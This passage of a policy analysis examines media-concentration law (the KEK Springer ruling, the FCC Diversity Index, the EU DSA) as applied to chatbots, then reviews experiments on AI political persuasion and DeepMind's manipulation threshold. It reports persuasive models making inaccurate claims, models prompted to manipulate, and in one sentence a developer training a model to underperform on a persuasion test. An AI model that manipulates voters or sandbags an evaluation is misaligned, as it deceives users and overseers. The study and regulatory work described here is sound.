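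The higher threshold limits licence holders. A company may run any number of national television channels unless it gains dominant power over opinion, which the law presumes once its channels reach 30% of viewing over a year (Media Ownership Monitor's *Rechtliche Bestandsaufnahme*). The law also presumes dominance at 25% if the company dominates a related media market, or if its influence across all media equals that of a television company with 30%. Companies can subtract two percentage points from their share for carrying regional programmes and three more for giving airtime to independent producers. The treaty contains no method for converting the influence of newspapers or websites into a share of television viewing.

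### The Springer decision

In August 2005 the publisher Axel Springer agreed to buy ProSiebenSat.1, Germany's largest private television group. The deal was worth €3.5 billion, and Springer's tabloid *Bild* had roughly 12 million readers, according to DW's *German Media Board Rejects Springer's Takeover Plans* (2006). The KEK, the media authorities' commission on concentration, had to rule on the deal. ProSiebenSat.1's 22.06% share of television viewing was below both thresholds, so the KEK converted the merged company's position in every other medium into television points and added them up. TNS Infratest's *Beurteilung der Rechenmethode der KEK zur Bestimmung von Meinungsmacht* (2006) sets out the calculation.

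| Medium | Merged company's share (%) | Weight | Television points (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 22.06 | 1 | 22 |
| Daily newspapers | 26 | 2/3 | 17 |
| TV listings magazines | 29 | 1/7 | 4 |
| Other magazines | 8.16 | 1/10 | 1 |
| Online | 5.7 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Radio | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Free advertising papers | 7.76 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 47 |
| Deduction for regional and independent programmes | | | −5 |
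| Result | | | 42 |

On 10 January 2006, the KEK refused to clear the takeover, which scored 42 points against a limit of 30. It had weighted each medium by how far it shared television's breadth, topicality and suggestive power, the Constitutional Court's three criteria. These criteria are a reason to count a newspaper for less than television, but they do not produce the figure of two-thirds. If the KEK had halved every weight except television's, the total would have been 29.9, below the limit.

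TNS Infratest, a market research firm working for the Bavarian media authority, which had to carry out the KEK's decision, called the weights arbitrary and also found problems in the shares. For newspapers, the KEK used copies sold, which is a poor measure of how many people read a paper or for how long. For websites, it started from 11.3% of the page views that the industry's measurement body recorded, then halved that because the body "perhaps" covered only half of all traffic. If the body covered only a quarter, the share should have been 2.8%.

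Magazines are the clearest case of a result that depended on how the KEK divided the market. It split them into listings magazines and all others, which gave Springer 5 points. If it had treated them as one market, with a weight between the two it had used, Springer would have received between 1.2 and 1.7 points. The firm warned that a regulator could use the method to deliberately raise or lower the number.

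TNS Infratest also objected that the totals exceed 100%. If Springer and ProSiebenSat.1 have 42% and the other television channels keep their 78%, the market adds up to 120%. The treaty asked for an equivalent in television terms, and such equivalents don't have to add up to 100, so this objection is weaker than it looks. The firm's stronger objection concerns Bertelsmann, which controlled the rival RTL channels. Bertelsmann scored 37 by the KEK's method, although the KEK had said the company's combination of television and press was not particularly weighty. The firm had to invent one of the weights in this calculation, but Bertelsmann still passes 30 without it.

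It suggested weighting media by the time people spend on them. In early 2005 the average German spent 220 minutes a day on television, 221 on radio, 44 online, 28 on newspapers and 12 on magazines. On those figures a newspaper share counts for about an eighth of a television share, and the merged company's score drops from 42 to about 23. The company's share of all the time people spent on these media would be about 12%. But time spent is not obviously a better guide to influence, since it gives an hour of pop music on the radio more weight than a careful read of the morning paper.

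Springer gave up the takeover, which the cartel office had also banned, but went on suing over the KEK's refusal. In 2012 a Bavarian court ruled that the KEK had exceeded its authority on several counts (Yliniva-Hoffmann, 2012, *BayVGH Upholds Axel Springer AG Complaint about P7S1 Takeover*). The court held that television share was the decisive factor and that, with this share at 22.06%, the KEK should not have counted the other media at all. The KEK should also have taken the five-point deduction from the television share before any other step.

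The Federal Administrative Court upheld the result in 2014. ProSiebenSat.1 had only about 17% after deductions, and the court reasoned that the further a company falls below 25%, the less its other media can make up the difference (Raab (2014), in *Federal Administrative Court Finds Axel Springer's Takeover of ProSiebenSat.1 Acceptable*). As these accounts describe them, neither ruling depended on whether two-thirds was the right weight for a newspaper.

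The court also set a normal minimum of 20% of viewing after deductions, so a company with less than 25% before them usually escapes review, as Mainzer Medieninstitut's *Vielfaltsicherung am Ende?* (2014) explains. KEK complained in an annual report that no large German television company has since reached the level at which the commission may look at its other media. According to a text from Medienanstalt Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, a state authority, the commission could not even have examined in depth a purchase of ProSiebenSat.1 by Google or Facebook. A chatbot company with no television channel is even further outside the system.

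In *Social Media, KI & Co*, KEK chairman Gounalakis (2025) writes that the internet now influences opinion in Germany more than any other medium. People aged 14 to 29 spend almost three times as long watching social media videos as scheduled television.

### A revenue threshold instead

The German states now want to replace the television test. *Staatsvertrag zu KI-Plattformen* (taz, September 2026) reported that they planned to regulate providers of AI-based information systems through a new media treaty. A consultation draft would extend concentration control to the whole "opinion market", including the press, online platforms and AI providers, according to *Medienaufsicht regelt* (Menschen Machen Medien, November). The draft would presume that a company has dominant power over opinion if its advertising and sales revenue in Germany exceeds a threshold, provisionally €4 billion. The company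 could try to rebut the presumption.

Revenue solves the KEK's conversion problem, because newspaper sales and chatbot subscriptions can both be counted in euros. But a free chatbot can have a very large audience and little income. The draft also discounts revenue for some contributions to diversity. A company that broadcasts a regional programme or gives airtime to an independent one could halve the revenue that counts, so the authorities would again be adjusting the number by judgement. Gounalakis objects that regulators should consider more than revenue, including how a service reaches people and whom it is aimed at.

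### The American Diversity Index

The FCC tried to derive the weights in its Diversity Index from evidence. In 2003 it wanted to relax its limits on owning newspapers and broadcast stations in the same area, and it needed a way to tell which mergers would leave too few independent voices. The FCC called the index "consumer-centric" because it used data on how Americans get their news. The agency used a survey about sources of local news to give television 33.8% of the total weight, newspapers 28.8%, radio 24.9% and the internet 12.5%.

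Within each medium, the FCC divided the weight equally among the outlets. In a city with five television stations, each got about 6.8 points, whether it was the most-watched station or a shopping channel. The agency then added up each owner's points, squared the totals and summed the squares to get an index, as competition authorities do to measure how concentrated a market is. Because of the squaring, mergers between large owners raise the index most. Two owners with 20 and 7 points contribute 449 to the index while they are separate, and 729 if they merge.

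The equal division led to strange results. Consumer Reports (2013), which opposed the new rules, pointed out that in New York a community college's television station and a home shopping channel each carried more weight than the *New York Times*. Around Tallahassee, Florida, a newspaper with a circulation under 10,000 counted for twice as much as the local CBS station, which had 59% of the television audience.

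In *Prometheus Radio Project v. F.C.C* (2004), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit sent the ownership limits back to the FCC. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Third Circuit Sends Broadcast Ownership Rules Back to FCC* (2004) summarises the court's objections to the index. The judges thought the FCC had given the internet too much weight, because most online news was national and the local news probably came from the websites of local newspapers and stations. Treating those sites as separate voices counted the same newsroom twice. The judges also saw no sense in ranking the media by importance and then treating every outlet within a medium as equal, since a college station with no local news adds little to the range of views.

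The FCC had defended the equal shares by saying that it was counting the voices available to people, not how popular each one was. This is a respectable aim for an agency wary of rewarding or punishing speakers for their success. The KEK took the opposite approach, using audience data within each medium and choosing the weights between media by judgement. A chatbot index would need good data both within and between media, and it would also inherit the double counting. If a chatbot summarises a newspaper's report, a regulator has to decide whether the influence belongs to the newspaper, the chatbot or both.

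### The European Union's thresholds

The EU's Digital Services Act uses an audience threshold without weights. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. OpenAI declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function, compared with 57.2 million for Reddit and 46.6 million for the gaming platform Roblox (Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*).

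The EU added ChatGPT to its list as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The service has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to elections, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The duties also include independent audits and access to data for researchers.

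The 159.1 million users who brought ChatGPT under the rules are only part of its European audience. The count leaves out conversations in which the model produces political arguments from its training alone. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that ChatGPT can answer without searching the web and that most people experience it as a chat. It is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function in its own right, but they see a case for treating it as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess anyway.

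The European Media Freedom Act includes a test of influence on public opinion but sets no numerical threshold. Article 22 requires member states to assess mergers that could significantly affect media pluralism. Authorities must consider, among other things, how a merger would affect the formation of public opinion, taking the online environment into account. Gounalakis welcomes the test's coverage of every kind of media but notes that it lacks sanctions. National lawmakers still have to supply the detail. In December 2025, the media regulator of Belgium's German-speaking community commented on draft rules for doing so (Medienrat, 2025).

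The test could apply to online platforms as well as media companies, but only when they merge (Hengeler Mueller's *New momentum for reform of media concentration control*). A chatbot that gained 100 million users without a merger would not trigger it.

### One chatbot, several scores

Whether ChatGPT passes an audience threshold depends on which users are counted. Its search function has three and a half times as many European users as the EU threshold of 45 million. But a law aimed at influence on opinion might count only the people who ask about news or politics. OpenAI's figure covers searches on any subject, so the share of such users has to be assumed. ChatGPT would reach the threshold if that share were about 28%. It would have 15.9 million relevant users if the share were one in ten, and 53 million if it were one in three.

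A regulator could instead follow the KEK and convert ChatGPT's share of use into television points. If ChatGPT has 60% of all chatbot use, it scores 40 points with the KEK's weight for newspapers, 30 with its weight for online media and 6 with its weight for magazines. The definition of the market matters just as much. If chatbots make up 5% of a wider online market, ChatGPT has 3% of that market and scores 1.5 points with the online weight.

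ChatGPT scores lowest when its audience is measured by time spent. Germans spent 10 hours and 53 minutes a day with media in 2024, according to Gounalakis. If ChatGPT's search users are as common in Germany as in the EU as a whole, and each spends ten minutes a day on the service, it accounts for about half a percent of the country's media time.

| Measure | Assumption | ChatGPT's score | Threshold |
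|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | None | 159.1 million | 45 million |
| Users asking about news or politics | 1 in 10 | 15.9 million | 45 million |
| Users asking about news or politics | 1 in 3 | 53 million | 45 million |
| Television points, newspaper weight | 60% of chatbot use | 40 | 30 |
| Television points, online weight | 60% of chatbot use | 30 | 30 |
| Television points, magazine weight | 60% of chatbot use | 6 | 30 |
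| Share of all media time | 10 minutes a day per user | 0.5% | 30% |

The 30% in the last row is only a point of comparison, since lawmakers would set a lower limit for a share of all media. Better data on use would narrow the range for the second measure but would not settle the weights, which depend on how much a minute with a chatbot changes people's views compared with a minute of television. Experiments that measure persuasion per conversation could supply part of that comparison. Until then, the count of users is the safest trigger, because it has no weights that an official could choose to catch a company they dislike. But the count measures only size, so the law would need other evidence that a large chatbot influences opinion.

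### Where the count breaks down

A simple audience count is less informative for a chatbot than for a television channel, whose viewers all see the same programme, which a regulator can record. One chatbot user may get help with a tax form while another gets arguments against the tax.

Television ratings have a milder version of this fault, since German law counts an hour of feature films the same as an hour of news. The law's defenders can argue that whoever controls a popular channel could fill it with politics tomorrow. This argument also applies to chatbots, because a company can change how its model discusses a subject for all its users at once. But audience size then measures potential influence, and a regulator would have to test the chatbot's answers to learn about its actual influence.

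The count also gets harder when companies build one model into many products. A phone assistant, a search engine and a bank's help page may all run on the same model, while each firm counts its own customers. German television law handles a similar problem by attributing a channel to any company that owns at least 25% of it, but a model developer usually owns no part of the products that use its model. A law could instead use the supply contract to attribute a product's users to the developer, but the firm that makes the product may have given the model instructions on politics. Attributing the users to only one company could miss the one responsible for any political slant, while attributing them to both would count them twice in the total audience.

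There may be no user count for downloaded models. A single download can serve one hobbyist or a website with a million visitors, and the developer cannot tell which. The KEK had a similar problem on a smaller scale in 2006, when it guessed what proportion of web traffic went unmeasured. Regulators could still require large websites to report their users, whatever model they run. But these reports would miss a campaign that uses a downloaded model to write social media posts, because the people who read the posts are not users of the model.

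An audience trigger also takes effect late. The EU was already considering whether to regulate ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act in October 2025, and the duties will apply about 15 months later. That delay is tolerable because the service stays legal in the meantime. Under a licensing law, a chatbot that passed the audience threshold would be unlawful until the agency approved it, and the agency would have to either cut off tens of millions of people or let the service run without permission. German law reduces this problem for small broadcasters by using audience forecasts, which is reasonable for a stream approaching 20,000 viewers. Few people could forecast which new chatbot will reach 45 million users, so lawmakers would probably have to allow a provisional licence while the agency decides.

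## How far conversations with AI change political views

An audience count measures how many people a chatbot could influence, but not how much one conversation changes a person's views. Researchers have measured that change in experiments with tens of thousands of participants. In most of these experiments, a few minutes of text conversation moved opinion by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale. But the researchers paid people to take part, usually measured opinions rather than votes, and found that most of the change had faded after about a month.

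### How to measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants first rate how far they agree with a political statement, say from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to two groups. One talks to a chatbot instructed to argue for the statement, and the other, the comparison group, talks to a chatbot about something nonpolitical. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the persuasion effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

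Random assignment makes the groups similar in age, party and stubbornness, so any difference between them at the end, apart from chance, must come from the conversation. The comparison group is necessary because people's answers can change when they are asked the same question twice. The first rating makes the estimate more precise and lets researchers see whether the chatbot persuaded opponents or only people who already partly agreed.

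Researchers report effects on two scales that are easy to confuse. Some experiments use ratings from 0 to 100, where an effect of 10 points means that the average rating rose by 10, which can happen without anyone changing sides. Others measure the share of people who support a policy, which is closer to a vote, and there an effect of 10 points means ten more supporters in every hundred people.

An experimenter can make sure that everyone in a group gets the message, but a television channel reaches only some of the people who could watch it. The economists DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect*, therefore calculated a persuasion rate, meaning the share of people who changed their behaviour because of a message, out of those who received it and were not already on its side. In its simplest form, which ignores changes in turnout, the formula is:

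persuasion rate = (difference in vote share ÷ difference in audience share) ÷ share of voters not already on that side

Suppose a party wins 0.5 percentage points more of the vote in towns that get a new channel, the channel's audience is 10 percentage points larger there, and half of the voters would have backed the party anyway. Dividing 0.5 by 10 shows that the channel won over 5% of its additional viewers. Only half of those viewers could have been won over, so dividing 5% by one half gives a persuasion rate of 10%.

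### The effect of Fox News on votes

The conservative Fox News Channel launched in October 1996, and neighbouring cable companies added it in different years. By November 2000, it was available in about a fifth of American towns. DellaVigna and Kaplan compared how the Republican presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in 9,256 towns with and without the channel. Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more where it was available. The towns that got it had not already been moving towards the Republicans, so the channel is the most likely cause.

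The persuasion rate depends heavily on who counts as a viewer. Fox News persuaded between 3% and 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican if viewers include anyone who recalled watching in the past week. The rate rises to between 11% and 28% if they include only people whose diaries recorded at least one full half-hour in a week, because the same number of votes is divided by a much smaller audience. In a later chapter, *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, DellaVigna and Kaplan calculate a separate rate for people who would not otherwise have voted.

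Only about 35% of households could get Fox News in 2000, so it raised the Republican vote share nationally by just 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points, or about 200,000 votes. DellaVigna and Kaplan think this probably decided that year's presidential election, which George W. Bush won by carrying Florida by 537 votes.

Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu later used Fox News's position in the cable line-up, which affects how much people watch it, to measure its effect on voting. In *Bias in Cable News*, they estimated that an extra 2.5 minutes a week raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 points among viewers who watched more because of the channel's position. That extra viewing adds up to more than two hours a year, whereas the AI experiments usually measure the effect of one short conversation.

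### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes of a chatbot's persuasiveness in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*. Their three experiments involved 76,977 adults in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants needed only two exchanges to earn their fee, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points on a 0-to-100 scale.

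Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behavior, could matter more. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two are thought to be the same size. That is more than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

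They also tried post-training for persuasion. They trained a second model on some 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which replies would shift a participant's opinion most. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. The method added 2.3 points for open-weight models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. It raised the effect of a small version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, also trained a small model to be more persuasive, but tested it on simulated listeners. A licence threshold based on computing power, which Altman called the easiest option when he spoke at the 2023 hearing, would miss small models like these.

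A model's persuasiveness also depended on the instructions it received before the conversation. A prompt to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques from political campaigning, moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's experiences), did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. Personalising the argument to a participant's views or background, a common fear about AI propaganda, added only 0.4 points on average, and no method of doing so added more than one point.

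The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Software that the researchers had checked against professional fact-checkers rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was prompted to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% with other prompts. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training shifted opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and almost 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

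But falsehood does not seem to have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A legal duty to be accurate might therefore improve what chatbots tell people without making them much less persuasive. Users would not reliably spot false claims themselves. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that whether participants thought their AI or human partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

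The researchers also used those contests to test whether the quantity of information explains AI's advantage. The AI normally wrote 294 words a message and answered in under a second, while champion debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. When the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages to match, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI only tied with debaters who had practised against it. This is good evidence that the quantity of information matters, although the test changed speed, length and the number of claims together.

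It is less clear whether conversation itself makes AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor personalised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Both teams found that personalisation adds little. Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments were far larger, so their result on conversation deserves more weight, but it may not hold for every model or issue.

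### Candidates and campaign advertisements

Most of these experiments concerned policies, but voters usually have firmer views on candidates, particularly in the last weeks of a campaign. Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether AI could persuade voters in four experiments, which *Nature* published in December 2025 as *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Three covered the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, and the fourth covered a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Conversations of three to five rounds shifted both candidate preferences and voting intentions by more than researchers usually find for political advertisements.

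Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign. The warning could have made people more resistant than usual or attracted people who enjoy an argument. In an accompanying commentary, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai wrote that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", because they have more information about some subjects than others. A chatbot could then mislead voters more on one side of a campaign than on the other without anyone intending it.

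Lin's team compared chatbots with advertisements from other researchers' experiments, with different participants. A fairer comparison tests both on the same people. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) did this with two versions of Claude in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* and found them no more persuasive than videos, including real campaign advertisements. Telling participants they were talking to an AI rather than a human did not change the effect.

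Newer models were more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 participants in all. They tested seven models from 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4. In the first experiment, some participants talked to a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others watched either a 30- to 60-second campaign video for the same policy or a nonpolitical video.

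The chatbots raised support for the policy by 20.3 percentage points, and the campaign video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, a technical fault showed people a blank page instead of the advertisement, so the researchers used an estimate of the advertisement's effect from their earlier study. The chatbots again had the larger effect, 13.6 points compared with 5.9, but this evidence is weaker because the two groups came from different studies.

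The comparison is between one conversation and one advertisement. In the median conversation, the chatbot wrote 614 words, which take far longer to read than a short video takes to watch. A campaign can also show someone the same advertisement ten times. The result is strong evidence that a conversation persuades more than a single viewing of an advertisement, but it does not show that chatbots persuade more per minute of a voter's attention.

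Claude was the most persuasive in both experiments overall, GPT and Gemini came in the middle, and Grok was usually last. But the order depended on the prompt. Half of the participants who talked to a chatbot got one that had merely received an instruction to persuade. The other half got one with the prompt for facts and evidence that had worked best in Britain. The second experiment, in November 2025, gave these results, in extra supporters per hundred people:

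| Model | Plain prompt | Facts-and-evidence prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 came first with one prompt and last with the other. The margins of error are wide, so the exact order is doubtful, but GPT-4.1 had shown a similar drop in the first experiment, from 17.1 to 12.7, with much smaller margins. A company's persuasion score therefore describes a model together with its instructions, and anyone who builds a product on the model can change those instructions. Automated tests of persuasiveness have the same problem, and they can also give conflicting results.

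These results complicate the British finding that persuasion comes from information. Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies. Conversations that relied on named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Shifts were larger when the chatbot urged participants to do something, such as call a state representative. Both findings could be right, because the ratings measured how prominent the evidence was, not how many claims the chatbot made. The strategies were also not randomly assigned, and the chatbot may have suggested action mainly to people who were already changing their minds.

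### From the experiment to the election

Much of the effect fades within weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the election experiments by Lin's team, roughly a third remained after more than a month. When Chen and colleagues tested the older Claude on immigration, support for the policy was 13 percentage points higher right after the conversation and about five points higher five weeks later. The effect of the human video faded at a similar rate.

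The experiments comparing AI with human experts had a longer follow-up, in which 2,782 participants rated their opinions again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Nearly two points is a large effect to remain after that long from one chat of about 14 minutes. But because most of the effect fades, a campaign that wanted votes would do better to hold its conversations in the final week before the election.

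The fading of persuasive effects matters less for a chatbot that people use regularly. The effect of Fox News did not shrink between 2000 and 2004, perhaps because its viewers kept watching. An assistant with a consistent political slant could renew its influence each time someone asked it about politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* leaves open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

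A voter also has to receive an argument before accepting it, and surveys ensure that people receive it by paying them. Chen and colleagues tried to recruit people outside a survey by buying advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisements, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. Judging by the transcripts, people recruited through Meta also seemed less willing to engage than the survey participants, so the conversations may have affected them less.

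The same team estimated that a chatbot would cost a campaign between $48 and $74 for each vote, against $100 for video advertisements. This comparison depends heavily on how much of the effect measured in a survey would carry over to the real world. The researchers had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to estimate this for advertisements, and the median answer was 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, for advertisements but assumed that chatbots would keep all of their effect. With the median answer, advertisements would cost about $7 a vote, far less than the chatbot.

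Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose assistants every week, sometimes about politics, so no one has to recruit an audience for them. But in the main experiments, the researchers told the model which side to argue for. Someone who asks an assistant to explain a tax proposal usually gets an answer that is not meant to persuade, and any slant in it probably has a smaller effect. The large measured effects therefore come from a kind of conversation that few people have, and the effects of ordinary conversations are much less certain.

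Changing an opinion is also different from changing behavior. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to support real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and electoral reform. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. This is a large effect on a real political act, but signing a petition takes little effort, and people did it minutes after the conversation.

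The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The version prompted to use facts and evidence was among the best at raising support for a petition's cause and the worst at getting people to sign. The researchers compared only 15 versions in the first experiment and eight in the second, so they could have missed a moderate link between the two effects. But opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already had. This suggests that a chatbot might affect an election more by getting supporters to vote than by converting opponents. A regulator who tested models only for changes of opinion would miss their effect on turnout.

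In a campaign, unlike in the experiments, the other side argues back after the conversation ends, and it can use the same models. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox News had less effect in towns with more cable channels, which fits the idea that competition weakens persuasion. Two opposing campaign chatbots might likewise cancel each other out, though perhaps not exactly. The 2025 models were more persuasive when arguing for the liberal side of an issue than for the conservative side. Chen and colleagues caution that the models always argued against the participant's existing view, so the gap may reflect differences between the participants.

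Different assistants' effects on political views are least likely to cancel out when one assistant is popular, because a voter who trusts it may never ask a rival the same question.

A field study could test several of these doubts at once. Campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. A campaign could choose at random which voters get a message, then check official records to see who voted. American records do not show how anyone voted, so to measure whether voters switched sides, the campaign would have to randomise whole voting districts and compare their results. Such a comparison would be much harder for an assistant like ChatGPT, which became available everywhere at once rather than town by town, as Fox News did.

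### A worked example

Suppose a campaign in an election with 10 million voters uses a chatbot to argue for its side of one policy issue, and 1% of voters talk to it, roughly the response to the Meta advertisements. The conversation wins 13 extra supporters for the policy in every 100 people, as in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, and 40% of that effect lasts until polling day. Suppose also that one in four people who still hold the new opinion votes differently because of it. This last figure is a guess, since people choose a candidate for many reasons.

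votes moved = 10,000,000 × 1% × 13% × 40% × 25% = 1,300

If all of these voters switch from the opponent, the gap between the two sides changes by 2,600 votes. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | New value | Votes moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who have the conversation | 1% | 10% | 13,000 |
| Immediate effect | 13 points | 20 points | 2,000 |
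| Immediate effect | 13 points | 3 points | 300 |
| Effect that lasts until polling day | 40% | 100% | 3,250 |
| Effect that lasts until polling day | 40% | 15% | 490 |
| Lasting changes of opinion that change a vote | 1 in 4 | All | 5,200 |
| Lasting changes of opinion that change a vote | 1 in 4 | 1 in 20 | 260 |
| Effect that a rival's chatbot cancels | None | Half | 650 |

The 20 points are roughly the shift the 2025 models produced on immigration, and the 3 points allow for people who pay less attention than survey participants. The 15% is close to the share of the effect that remained after 5 to 10 months. Chen and colleagues made the assumption in the sixth row when they counted every lasting change of opinion as a vote.

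The chatbot moves about 11 votes if all the unfavourable values hold at once, with 1% of voters taking part, and 200,000 votes, or 2% of the electorate, if all the favourable values do. Better models account for little of that range. Going from 13 points to 20 adds 700 votes, while reaching ten times as many people adds 11,700.

The national effect of Fox News, 0.15 to 0.2 points, would be worth 15,000 to 20,000 votes in an election of this size. To match that with the starting values, the campaign would have to get 12% to 15% of all voters to talk to its chatbot. At the cost of Chen and colleagues' unpaid Meta advertisements, about $3.68 a conversation, this would take $4 million to $6 million, if the campaign could find enough people willing to talk.

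A slanted general-purpose assistant could move many more votes than the campaign's chatbot, even if its effect on each user were much weaker. Suppose half of the voters ask the same assistant about politics, and regular use keeps support for a policy among them one percentage point higher than it would otherwise be. If one in four of these changes affects a vote, the assistant moves 12,500 votes, nearly ten times as many as the campaign's chatbot. But the one-point effect is also a guess. If the effect were a tenth of a point, the assistant would move 1,250 votes, about the same as the campaign's chatbot.

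## Turning persuasion scores into a legal threshold

Experiments can give a chatbot a persuasion score, but a licensing law would also have to specify which score is too high. That threshold would need a defined task, a repeatable score, a cut-off tied to harm, and resistance to gaming. England's drink-driving limit, which makes it an offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood, meets similar requirements. The law defines what the laboratory measures, and a second laboratory would get nearly the same figure. Crash records link higher readings to more deaths, and a driver can do little to lower the reading except drink less.

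The nearest precedents are the capability thresholds that AI companies have set for themselves. When a model's measured ability exceeds a threshold, extra duties apply.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes rules for handling severe risks from its models. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced in September 2025 that the rules would include a capability level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. The April 2026 revision, *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), still calls the level exploratory and does not quantify "substantially" or "severe".

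When a model reaches the level, the company has to write a safety case, an argument that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before the public release. The framework also recommends protecting the model's parameters from theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals. At a slightly lower alert threshold, the company must study the model more closely.

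A regulator could copy most of this procedure. But DeepMind judges its own models, and it may judge a model more leniently if a rival has already released an equally capable one with weaker safeguards, because another release would then add little risk. If every company could use that argument, the first careless release would lower the standard for all of them.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the nine human studies behind the level, which involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India and covered public policy, investments and health. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal such as winning support for a policy. Others read cards that argued for one side. Afterwards, participants in the policy studies could sign what they believed was a real petition and donate part of their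 bonus to a campaign group.

One set of instructions told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. A second set gave it the same kind of goal without mentioning the tactics, and told it not to deceive. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained at least one tactic under the first set and 8.8% under the second. Yet the two sets did not differ significantly in how often they changed opinions on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change, perhaps because the model used them on people who were already resisting.

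These results suggest that the number of manipulative tactics in a transcript would be a poor measure of influence, though regulators might like to use it as a score because the tactics are easy to count. The count might still serve a rule against manipulative conduct, but a threshold for influence needs tests on people.

Persuasion test results don't transfer well between topics or countries. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the cards in the comparison group were unusually persuasive. A model's score can therefore fall because the comparison material is more persuasive. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a threshold set on American data would be a guess if applied in India.

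*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) explains that DeepMind has published its materials so that others can run the same studies. That makes the score easier to repeat but also easier to game, because a developer who has seen the test can train a model to do badly on it.

### OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion

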